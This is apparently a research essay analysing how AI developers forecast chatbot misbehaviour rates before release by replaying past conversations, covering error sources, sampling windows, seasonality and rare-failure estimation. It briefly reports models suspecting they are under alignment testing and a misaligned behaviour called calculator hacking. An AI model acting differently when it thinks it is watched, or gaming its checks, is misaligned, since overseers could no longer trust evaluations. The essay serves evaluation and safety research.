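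Chance may also affect the two kinds of error differently. If the replay on a model's own prefixes used the same conversations as the production measurement, those two rates would share some random variation. The forecast and the own-prefix replay use separate conversations, so chance would widen the gap between their rates and somewhat exaggerate the prefix-distribution error.

The two GPT-5.2 runs may have used different versions of the replay software, which would be a more serious problem. If Williams and colleagues produced 5.2→5.1 before they improved the software and 5.2→5.2 afterwards, the division would count the effect of the improvement as prefix-distribution error.

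Different software could have a large effect. The revision of the GPT-5.4 forecasts roughly doubled the one for sexual content, although the software may not have been the only change. The apparent prefix-distribution error for the same category in GPT-5.2 is 2.7×, so different software could account for much of it. Harassment fits this explanation less well, because the revision lowered the GPT-5.4 forecast for harassment, whereas GPT-5.2's rate is higher on its own prefixes than on GPT-5.1's. The published rates are not enough to separate the effect of the software from that of the prefixes.

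The recalculation also leaves out the categories where GPT-5.4's environment error was most severe, because the appendix table covers only disallowed content. One published comparison suggests that GPT-5.2's environment errors were larger outside disallowed content. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of production conversations but only 0.007% of replays on its own prefixes, a 2.6-fold difference.

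In a reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post, one commenter attributes this gap to tools. Unexpected events, such as a tool returning an error, sometimes make a model suspect it is being tested, and the commenter thinks this is why models suspect tests more often in production than in replays without simulated tools. If so, the gap is another environment error caused by tools. No commenter discusses the split between environment and prefix-distribution error.

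The finding that the environment caused most of the error therefore applies to the worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, above all calculator hacking. It is weak evidence about disallowed content in other releases, where the prefixes may matter as much as the environment or more. For a developer interested mainly in self-harm or violent wrongdoing, a realistic replay may not remove most of the error.

Recent prefixes did not guarantee a small error either. The forecast for GPT-5.2 used four weeks of GPT-5.1 traffic, ending two days before GPT-5.2's release, and had a median prefix-distribution error of 1.7×. The forecast for GPT-5.1 used 14 weeks of GPT-5 traffic and had a median of 1.2×. The two releases differed in other ways, so this comparison does not show that longer windows work better. For example, the router change on the day of GPT-5.2's release could have altered the mix of conversations,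 however recent the sample was.

### Checks after OpenAI improved the replay

OpenAI expects environment error to be easier to reduce than prefix-distribution error, because a developer can make a replay more realistic but cannot observe future users. In the GPT-5.5 system card (April 2026), OpenAI still acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates, which it found by comparing GPT-5.4's production and replayed replies on the same distribution of conversations.

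According to the card, OpenAI also suspected that its software for removing identifying details made the grader wrongly flag some replies for fabricated facts, and that this affected GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently. A model that reads the altered text in a replay may also produce a different number of false flags than one that read the original in production. The three-way comparison would count this difference as environment error, even if the tools and system prompt were perfectly realistic. It might have contributed to the low GPT-5.4 forecast for fabricated facts, but OpenAI has not shown that it did.

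By July, the environment error for disallowed content was small. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, the median error against production was 1.2×. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories, and OpenAI judged the results mostly consistent with chance. Replays can also be realistic when the model uses tools. In a test on employees' Codex sessions, OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools, and GPT-5.4's replayed and production rates of misalignment were just about within each other's error bars.

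These checks do not measure prefix-distribution error, because in each the model replays its own prefixes. The natural next test would have been to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release, but OpenAI had changed the simulation software so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI reports the predicted change in rates between two simulations. Both use GPT-5.5 prefixes, but GPT-5.6 Sol writes the replies in one and GPT-5.5 writes them in the other. Comparing the two removes any distortion from the replay set-up that affects both models' rates by the same factor. It doesn't account for a change in prefixes, because neither simulation includes conversations from after the release.

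Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the card's greater emphasis on production traffic because he cares more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts. But the forecasts describe the previous model's traffic. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would increase by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. In the recalculation for GPT-5.2, replacing old prefixes with the model's own changed that category's rate by a factor of 2.7. Even if different software caused half of that change on a logarithmic scale, the remaining factor of 1.6 would exceed the predicted factor of 1.4.

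## The evidence for sampling recent traffic

Williams and colleagues suspect that newer prefixes would have reduced the prefix-distribution error. They state this as fact in a heading, but in the text below it they write only that recent data "may have been preferable". They changed their minds after looking at how misbehaviour rates varied from week to week.

### Weekly rates while the model stays the same

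For each category, Williams and colleagues calculated the misbehaviour rate in each week of production traffic from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They dropped weeks with less than half the median weekly sample, and left out GPT-5.4 because its data cover too little of its deployment. They then compared how much the rate varied between weeks within a deployment with how much it changed from one deployment to the next. They expressed both as symmetric ratios, like the forecast errors.

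The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, changes between deployments were larger, so the largest changes came with a new model.

A deployed model's rate of misbehavior can change only if the conversations change, if OpenAI adjusts something else in the system, or by chance. If the conversations explain most of the variation, a forecast based on traffic from the wrong weeks could be less accurate than one that ignored the new model altogether. Williams and colleagues infer that using only the latest traffic may reduce forecast error, particularly the part due to prefixes. They say this takes the results at face value, even though OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments.

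The reversal above the 75th percentile limits how much newer prefixes could help. Developers most want warning of the largest changes, which depend more on the new model than on the week sampled. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1. A developer could have found it by replaying GPT-5.1 on GPT-5's conversations, but not by studying GPT-5's own replies from any week.

### Changes to the system prompt

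The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. If OpenAI rewrote it in October and GPT-5 then claimed half as often to be working in the background, the weekly rate of such claims would show a large and lasting fall, even though users were still sending the same messages.

This drop would be a poor reason to prefer November's prefixes to September's. In a replay that imitates the coming release, the candidate model gets the new system prompt, regardless of which prompt the original conversation used. The old prompt affects the forecast only through the earlier replies that remain in the prefix. A system prompt change can therefore look just like a lasting change in traffic but make little difference to the forecast.

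Another difficulty is that the weekly rates describe the old model, while forecast error depends on the conversations in which the candidate misbehaves, which may not be the ones in which the old model did. If a surge in violent role-play doubles GPT-5's rate for two weeks but GPT-5.1 refuses those requests, including those weeks in the sample makes no difference to GPT-5.1's forecast. Measuring the candidate's weekly rates directly would require replaying it on each week's prefixes separately.

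### Variation due to chance

Some of the weekly variation would occur even if the true rate never changed, because each week contains few flagged replies. Williams and colleagues list about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over 52 days, or roughly 27,000 a week. GPT-5.2's production rate for hate is 17.8 per 100,000, close to the median of the 20 categories, so a week would contain about five replies flagged for hate.

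The production samples may have contained more than 200,000 replies. At that size, Jeffreys smoothing would raise a small rate by 0.25 per 100,000, but several of GPT-5.2's smoothed rates match the unsmoothed ones to one decimal place, which requires more than 500,000 replies. The table below therefore shows the effect of chance for both sizes. If an average week contains k flagged replies, chance alone will make half of all pairs of weeks differ by a factor of at least about e^(0.674√(2/k)).

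| Category, GPT-5.2 | Production rate per 100,000 | Typical difference between two weeks by chance, 200,000 replies in total | The same, 500,000 replies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| Hate | 17.8 | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Violence | 11.4 | 1.7× | 1.4× |

Real changes between deployments were not much larger than this. The published rates for nine categories of disallowed content changed by a median of about 1.6× across the transitions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Chance affects these rates less because they cover whole deployments. If the weekly analysis compared single weeks with whole deployments in this way, chance could account for much of the variation within a deployment in a typical category. It would account for even more if the analysis measured variation as the highest weekly rate divided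 by the lowest, because that ratio tends to grow with the number of weeks.

Chance has much less effect on the measured rates of common misbehaviours. If the rate of fabricated facts doubled between two weeks, something must have changed, although it could have been the system prompt. The weekly charts include error bars, so readers can check whether chance could explain a change in any category. The comparison of medians is harder to interpret because it gives rare and common categories equal weight.

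### Why the order of the weeks matters

Even a real change in traffic is a reason to prefer recent data only if the change lasts. The example below uses the same six invented rates, per 100,000 replies, in different orders.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Average | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent drift | 9 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
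| Passing variation | 10 | 16 | 9 | 17 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 10 |

With persistent drift, forecasting week 7 from week 6 gives an error of 1.1×, compared with 1.4× for the six-week average. With passing variation, the average is the better forecast, with an error of 1.3× compared with 1.5× for week 6. The highest week is 1.9 times the lowest in both cases, so this ratio can't show which forecast is better.

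A developer could test whether recent data helps by comparing weeks that are different distances apart. If weeks six apart differ more than neighbouring weeks do, the changes are accumulating and newer data should help. If they differ by the same amount, the developer gains nothing from using only the latest week and loses the benefit of averaging over many weeks.

Williams and colleagues do not report such a comparison, although their weekly series could support a rough one. The three deployments cover only about 25 weeks before exclusions, 14 of them from GPT-5's, the longest, and weeks from different deployments also differ in model. So the weekly analysis shows that rates changed during deployments, but not that the latest week would have best predicted the next model's rates.

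### How old the prefixes were

The study's sampling windows differ considerably in length and age. The table below gives the dates that Williams and colleagues published and the gaps calculated from them. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the target is each model's own sampling window.

| Model forecast | Source and dates of prefixes | Length of sampling window | Target window | Days from last prefix to start of target | Days between midpoints |
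|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5, 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 97 days | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 1 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1, 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 28 days | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 2 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 52 days | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 40 | 73 |

The method calls for recent conversations, but the GPT-5.4 forecast used prefixes that were on average about ten weeks older than the traffic it was meant to predict. Even the newest were almost six weeks old when the target window began.

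A developer can make a sample newer by dropping its oldest weeks, which shortens the window, or by sampling until closer to the release. For GPT-5.4, the midpoints of the sampling and target windows are 73 days apart. The gap between the windows accounts for 40 of those days, the length of the sampling window for about 26, and the length of the target window for about seven. Most of the possible improvement would therefore have come from sampling later, which would not have required a shorter window.

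If the team had instead used GPT-5.2 traffic from the last four weeks before the release, 5 February to 4 March, the gap would have been eight days and the midpoints 29 days apart. Replaying and grading 200,000 prefixes takes time, which may explain why the forecasts registered on 6 March didn't use the previous week's traffic. The revised forecasts came out more than six weeks later, when logs were available for the whole period before the release.

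For GPT-5.1, almost all the distance between the midpoints of the sampling and target windows came from the length of the sampling window. Using only the last four weeks of GPT-5 traffic would have reduced that distance from 63 days to 28. For GPT-5.2, the team had already used a four-week window that ended two days before the target window began, so sampling more recent traffic would have helped little.

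The study therefore doesn't compare a consistently long window with a consistently recent one.

### Replaying GPT-5.2 on older conversations

A developer would isolate the effect of age by replaying one candidate model on prefixes of different ages. Williams and colleagues come closest to this in an appendix chart, which plots GPT-5.2's rates on prefixes from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 next to its production rates. The midpoint of the GPT-5 prefixes is 103 days before that of GPT-5.2's own traffic, and the midpoint of the GPT-5.1 prefixes is 41 days before it.

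If traffic drifts persistently, the rate on GPT-5.1's prefixes (5.2→5.1) should usually be closer to the rate on GPT-5.2's own prefixes (5.2→5.2) than the rate on GPT-5's prefixes (5.2→5) is. All three rates are simulated, so any replay bias they share would cancel out. If age made no difference, each of the two older sets would be closer in about half the categories. GPT-5.1's set would have to be closer in at least 15 of 20 categories for chance to be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02), and this threshold assumes that the categories vary independently.

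The paper's tables leave out the 5.2→5 rates, and Williams and colleagues do not discuss the comparison or use it to argue for recent data.

Even a clear result would have more than one explanation. Each set of prefixes contains earlier replies written by its own model, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so the two sets differ in more than age. OpenAI also changed how it routed some sensitive conversations during GPT-5's deployment. Replaying GPT-5.2 separately on GPT-5 conversations from August and from early November would avoid the first problem, because GPT-5 wrote the earlier replies in both.

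### Prefixes that are two years old

The study does compare old and new prefixes numerically, but the old ones come from a different population of users. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. A one-sided test on the log-likelihood scores gave p = 0.00014, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

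The recent traffic in this comparison consists of the windows in the table above. The result therefore shows that OpenAI's own conversations from the previous few months beat public conversations from two years earlier. It is little help to a developer choosing between the last four weeks of traffic and the last fourteen.

Age is also only one of several differences between WildChat and the production samples. WildChat's users had agreed to the publication of their chats, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. Sheahan and Carroll note that 3% of their sample consists of a single message that only greets the model. The team also sampled WildChat differently, replacing the final reply in each conversation, so long conversations didn't get the extra weight they have in the production samples.

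The errors are especially large in categories involving tools and longer tasks, probably because WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. Production logs from ten weeks ago would have a similar gap only if users had since taken up a new kind of task, for instance after the launch of a new tool.

Old conversations were still quite informative. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll, whose analysis also included o3 and GPT-5, found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and production rates on a logarithmic scale. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of 11 of the production rate. That is too imprecise to predict a moderate change in one category, but it is enough to separate common misbehaviours from rare ones.

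The comparison also allows a rough estimate of how much slow drift could matter over a few weeks. The midpoint of the WildChat collection is a little over two years before the target windows, while the midpoints of OpenAI's samples are about two months before them. If this difference in age caused the entire difference between 2.44× and 1.75×, and the extra error built up evenly on a logarithmic scale, then removing two months of age would reduce the average error from 1.75× to about 1.7×. Assuming that drift accumulates like a random walk gives almost the same answer.

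This calculation applies only to changes that build up gradually over years. It could badly understate the effect of a sudden change, such as a new feature that OpenAI launches between the end of sampling and the release of the new model. It also averages across all categories, so one category could drift much faster. Still, nothing in the WildChat result suggests that the ordinary ageing of conversations over two months causes large errors.

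### Do users' messages drift persistently?

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies the same collection and gives better evidence that changes in users' messages accumulate. It examines how WildChat users' opening messages changed and how the change affected small models' performance. Its method, LENS, compares messages across time, groups of users and places.

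The comparison over time used 479,000 English conversations, sorted by date and divided into 12 equal groups labeled "months". MAUVE measured how much the messages had changed. It converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scores two collections of text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for collections that are more alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, while training messages scored an average of 0.54 against messages from a later month.

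Seegmiller and Preum also found that this difference grew with the time between the two sets, as it would under persistent drift. If the mix of messages had only varied around a fixed average, messages from many months ago would have been as similar to the latest ones as messages from the month before.

They then tested whether the drift affected the quality of a model's answers. In each of 64 comparisons, they trained one copy of a small language model on conversations up to one month and another copy on conversations up to a later month. Both copies answered 100 messages from the later month, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three base models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.

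The copy with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, with nearly all the rest tied. Excluding ties, it lost about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean that newer data made no difference. It tended to do worse the older its data was. Seegmiller and Preum's abstract reports a much higher average loss rate of 73%, but that average also includes comparisons between groups of users, where the loss rate was 87%, and between places, where it was 88%.

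The design tests when to stop sampling more than how long the window should be. Both copies' training data began at the start of the collection, but one set ended earlier. In the comparison of months 0 to 2 with months 0 to 5, for example, the newer set still contained many old conversations. The modest advantage of the newer data is therefore a reason to include the latest weeks, but the design doesn't test whether a developer should also discard the older ones.

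The comparisons between groups of users suggest that general measures of change can mislead. Users were grouped by when they first used the service and how heavily they used it. The groups had an average MAUVE score of 0.61, so their messages differed less than messages from different months. Yet a model trained on one group and tested on another lost 87% of the time, about twice the rate in the comparisons over time. This may be partly because the two training sets in the comparisons over time covered overlapping periods, whereas the user groups were entirely separate.

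Misbehaviour forecasts predict a different outcome from the one Seegmiller and Preum measured, which was how well models answered ordinary messages after training on older ones. A deployment simulation also does not train the candidate on its prefixes. When Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of messages, they found that later ones tended to be longer and to include more detailed formatting instructions. One asked the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney using a fixed template. A growing share of such messages would lower MAUVE but might have no effect on rates of harassment or self-harm.

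Drift in WildChat may also differ from drift in ChatGPT. People came to WildChat for free access to models they might otherwise have paid for, and the mix of users may have changed as more people heard about it. There is therefore good evidence that drift persisted in one public collection over about a year, but only suggestive evidence that it persists over the few months that matter between two ChatGPT releases.

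### What OpenAI has sampled since

OpenAI's later system cards do not show which window works best, because they give no sampling dates for the ChatGPT forecasts. The GPT-5.5 card, published two months before the study, describes the conversations as broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 traffic. The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, refers only to past GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI warns in both cards that forecasts can be wrong because traffic changes over time.

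The release dates limit how old the prefixes can be. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March and OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April, so the GPT-5.4 conversations were at most seven weeks old. The GPT-5.5 conversations behind the GPT-5.6 forecasts were at most about 11 weeks old. With releases this frequent, a developer who wanted a much longer window would have to include conversations with models from two or more releases ago.

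OpenAI has been able to use newer data for its own employees' coding sessions. It drew prefixes for the GPT-5.6 forecasts from a mixture of GPT-5.5 sessions and sessions with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had done the same for GPT-5.5. Sessions with a nearly finished model address two causes of prefix-distribution error, because they are recent and their earlier replies come from a model very similar to the candidate.

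This is possible because employees use a model before its public release. The sessions show what employees do with a coding agent, and OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure the safety of the public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another simulation, of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's safety overview does not give the dates the tasks came from.

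## What a long history adds: seasons, rare contexts and new misbehaviours

Williams and colleagues sampled long windows because older conversations may cover more kinds of use and make forecasts less sensitive to the season. Chatbot use varies over the year, but a window of a few months is too short to average out a yearly cycle. Covering more kinds of use is a stronger reason for long windows, especially for finding misbehaviours nobody has seen before.

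### How use follows the calendar

Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour and in every month. Other topics varied with the calendar. According to TechRadar's *AI chatbots are now integrated 'into the full texture of human life'*, programming peaked on weekdays and gaming at weekends, and education topics dipped over the summer. Costa-Gomes told IBM that she had expected conversations about relationships to fluctuate only slightly on Valentine's Day, but the spike was obvious.

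Nine months of data are not enough to fully distinguish a seasonal change from a lasting trend. By September, people were asking Copilot more about society, culture and history than at the start of the year, so part of the summer dip in education could have been a permanent move to other topics. GeekWire (2025) reports that the study excluded school accounts, so the study may also understate the effect of school terms.

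Data from students give some idea of how much use varies with the academic calendar. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) reports daily requests to a physics course's chatbot in September 2024. The early peaks were 16 and 19 requests a day. Use rose to 57 around 20 September, during a module on quantum mechanics, and to 92 on the day of the first exam, about five times the early peaks. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses the complete chat histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. They had fewer conversations during the spring break, the summer and the December holidays, though with so few students, a handful of heavy users could shape the pattern. The physics course's exam-day peak may also be sharper than it would be across a whole country, where exams fall on different days.

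The season affects a forecast of the misbehaviour rate only if it changes the mix of riskier and safer kinds of conversation. If every kind of use halved in December, the rate would stay the same.

Sampling by user message gives extra weight to seasonal topics that involve long conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses Australian conversations from WildChat, where tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translations 1.35. A thousand extra tutoring conversations in exam season would therefore add about 2.3 times as many prefixes as a thousand extra translations.

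### Whether a longer window removes the season

Daily and weekly cycles don't require a long history, because even one full week contains the right mix of hours and weekdays. Length matters more if the sample includes part of a week. For example, ten days starting on a Friday include four weekend days, or 40% of the days instead of the usual 29%.

A yearly cycle is much harder to average out. Suppose that a misbehaviour rate rises and falls smoothly once a year, from 20% below its average to 20% above it. If a sampling window covers a fraction f of the year, the swing that remains in its average is

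sin(πf) / (πf)

of the original. The table applies this to a target window from 7 to 21 days after release. Every sample except the last ends on the release date, and nothing but the season changes.

| Sample | Share of the seasonal swing that remains | Largest error due to the season, relative to the yearly average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks | 99% | 9% |
| Last 14 weeks | 89% | 20% |
| Last 26 weeks | 64% | 26% |
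| Last 52 weeks | 0% | 20% |
| Same two weeks a year earlier | Nearly all | 0% |

A fourteen-week window, the longest in OpenAI's study, would remove only 11% of the seasonal swing. Its midpoint is also further from the target season than that of a four-week window, so its largest error is about twice as large. A half-year window is worse still, because much of its sample comes from the opposite season. A full year removes the cycle from the sample, but the rate in the target window still differs from the yearly average by up to 20%.

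Real seasons change more abruptly than this. If the Christmas holidays ran from 20 December to 4 January, they made up 16 of the 52 days in the GPT-5.2 sample, or 31%, but only 4% of a year. If a misbehaviour were half as common during the holidays and traffic were the same every day, the forecast for March would be too low by a factor of about 1.2. The error would be smaller if people used ChatGPT less over the holidays, because those days would supply fewer prefixes.

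GPT-5's 14-week window began during many students' summer holidays, so its last four weeks would have been a better match for a late-autumn forecast.

A short recent window is vulnerable to brief events, which can take up a large part of it. The last four weeks before GPT-5.4's release included Valentine's Day. If encouragement of emotional reliance had been three times as common as usual that day, the four-week average would have been 7% higher, and the average for a one-week window containing that day would have been 29% higher. A few weeks are usually enough to limit the effect of a single day, but not that of a long holiday.

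Whether a developer should sample a full year depends on the period the forecast covers. A full-year sample suits a forecast of the average rate over the next year, which will include every season. But OpenAI released GPT-5.4 only 12 weeks after GPT-5.2, and the study measured its rates over two weeks.

Data from the same weeks of the previous year better match the season being forecast, but other things change over a year. For example, if a misbehaviour occurred only in technical conversations, the year's fall in requests for technical help would make a forecast from last year's mix too high by a factor of 2.4. Last year's sample would then beat one from recent weeks only if the season changed the rate by more than that. The users of reasoning models also differed last year, since hardly any free users chose such models before August 2025.

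### Contexts that recent weeks do not contain

An old sample is more useful when a recent one contains almost none of the relevant conversations. In an invented example, questions about tax returns make up 0.5% of messages in the filing season, the ten weeks before the deadline, and 0.01% during the rest of the year. A new model misbehaves in 1% of its replies to these questions and never elsewhere, so its true rate during the season is 5 per 100,000. The developer replays 200,000 prefixes before releasing the model at the start of the season.

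| Source of the prefixes | Tax prefixes in the sample | Expected misbehaving replies | Chance of at least one | Expected forecast per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous autumn | 20 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1 |
| Whole previous year | 208 | 2.1 | 88% | 1.0 |
| Previous filing season | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99% | 5.0 |

The full-year sample would probably reveal the problem, but a forecast based on it would be too low by a factor of almost five. Estimating a rate requires prefixes in the same proportions as after release, whereas a sample can reveal a misbehaviour as long as it contains enough of the conversations that trigger it. A developer who only wants to discover misbehaviours can therefore include far more tax questions than users will ask, or skip thousands of similar recipe requests.

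A few conversations on a topic may not be enough to cover it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning, but the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most dangerous paraphrase. A long history helps because it contains more people's ways of asking the same thing.

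World events create contexts that don't follow the calendar. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named the wrong earthquake, and repeated its answer when the user questioned it. A sample from weeks without a major earthquake would be unlikely to contain such a conversation.

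This conversation would also be difficult to replay a year later. The failure depended on what a web search returned in the minutes after the earthquake, and by then the same search would find complete reports. Unless the developer had saved the original results, the new model would have an easier task than the original model did. Old prefixes that depend on information from the time can therefore add variety to a sample without reproducing the conditions that caused a failure.

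New misbehaviours can arise in ordinary contexts. Calculator hacking, the only new type of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, came from a change in the model. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so replaying GPT-5.1 on a few weeks of GPT-5's conversations would almost certainly have revealed it. The study therefore provides no example of a misbehaviour that only a long history could have revealed.

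### How common a new misbehaviour has to be

Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4's production traffic would contain no new type of misalignment above a certain rate. To set that rate, they had to decide how common a type must be before its absence from the audit counts as evidence.

They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the audit would find any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They then allowed a total chance of 5% of missing a type above the threshold, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

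Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10.

With N at about 700,000 replies, θ is 2.86 per 100,000. A misbehaviour at this rate would occur about 20 times in the sample on average. The average has to be well above ten because the count varies by chance. If the average were exactly ten, the sample would contain fewer than ten cases 46% of the time.

The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, which is consistent with the prediction if the audit catches every type of misbehaviour that occurs ten times. Williams and colleagues offer only one real case as evidence of the audit's sensitivity, calculator hacking, which was relatively common. Detection also depends on the judge. In Sheahan's tests of AI judges on a related task, GPT-5 found problems more reliably than the older o3 and o1. If the audit found only half of all cases, a misbehaviour would have to be twice as common to be detected as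 often.

The threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 applies to the check after release. The forecasts used smaller samples. The expected count of 20 hardly changes with sample size, so the threshold for 200,000 replies would be about 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 known categories had rates below this in GPT-5.4's production traffic, including extremism and unsafe assistance with self-harm. If one of these had been a new type of misbehaviour, an audit before release could have missed it under the same standard.

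The result also covers only the average rate between 12 and 26 March, so it is no evidence about failures that occur mainly in December. Spreading a fixed number of replays over a whole year would cover December, but would include fewer examples of any failure confined to a short period. If a misbehaviour occurred in only one week of the year, its rate that week would have to reach about 150 per 100,000 for a year-long sample of 700,000 replies to meet the same standard. That is 52 times the threshold for a sample taken entirely from that week.

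### Failures too rare for an ordinary sample

At OpenAI's stated limit of one case in 200,000 messages, a replay of 200,000 prefixes would contain one case on average and have a 63% chance of containing at least one. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of that size and about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A developer would need about 30 million prefixes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

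Replacing old prefixes with recent ones, or the reverse, does not change these numbers if the failure is equally common in both. Yet even rare failures matter for a large chatbot. If a service writes a billion replies a day, a failure that affects one in 10 million would happen 100 times a day.

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for these cases but did not try it in the study. The developer divides the logs into groups, called strata, and samples the risky ones more heavily. To correct for this, the developer weights each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

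estimated rate = Σ W_s (k_s / n_s).

Here W_s is the share of traffic in group s, n_s is the number of replies sampled from it, and k_s is the number of those replies that contain misbehaviour.

Suppose one message in 10,000 belongs to a risky group and the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, so the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. Replaying 20,000 prefixes from the risky group would produce about 20 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in this sample, 20/20,000, by the group's share of messages, 1/10,000, recovers the overall rate. An ordinary sample would need about 200 million replies to contain as many failures.

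A long history is useful here because risky prefixes are rare. If they occur once in 10,000 messages, the developer would have to search about 200 million messages to find 20,000 of them. The log doesn't need to contain each group of conversations in the right proportion, because the weights correct for that. An old log can therefore supply the prefixes even if it is a poor guide to how common they will be, but the weights still have to describe the traffic after release.

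The developer also needs a way to recognise risky prefixes. Sheahan had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and these were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This helps find problems in past conversations, but a one-in-10-million failure would still be far too rare to sample if it were twice as likely.

If the grouping misses some risky prefixes, the correction can make the estimate very unstable. Suppose the developer also samples 200,000 prefixes from the supposedly safe group and finds one failure. Because this group makes up almost all traffic, that failure would add 5 in a million to the estimated rate, 50 times the total in the example. If the sample contained no failure, the estimate would leave out whatever risk remained in the group.

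### Estimating the risk of each prefix

Angell and colleagues developed a method to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, even if almost all its replies are safe. Many prompts carry a small risk. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful questions once each, using its most likely wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

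To avoid generating so many answers, they make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, and sample from that version. Each harmful answer then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x, q(x) is the unsafe version's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

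(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Importance sampling takes answers from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for how much more likely that version is to give them. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

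The method needs access to the model's weights, which the model's developer has. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason before answering, so they do not show how well the method would work for long ChatGPT conversations with a Thinking model. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to reasoning and longer conversations but have not tested the extensions.

Whether this reduces the need for a long history depends on where the failures occur. If a model has a tiny chance of failing on almost any prompt, importance sampling on a few thousand recent prefixes could reveal the problem. If it fails only when someone asks about an unusual tax form, sampling more replies to other questions won't reveal it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, is closer to the second problem. It tests ways of searching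 for inputs that cause a rare output, but it uses small models and a formally specified distribution of inputs, which we don't have for real users.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely a given behaviour is on the riskiest prompts that a developer has not yet seen. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, and track how the highest values of p grow as the number of prompts increases. They assume that, for the riskiest prompts, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor.

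For example, suppose that the riskiest 1% of prompts have a p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. Using natural logarithms, −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again for the riskiest 0.01%, it reaches 6.1, or a p of about 0.2%. Another fall of a third, for the riskiest 0.001%, gives a p of about 1.7%. A developer with 1,000 prompts can thus estimate how high p might be for the worst of 100,000.

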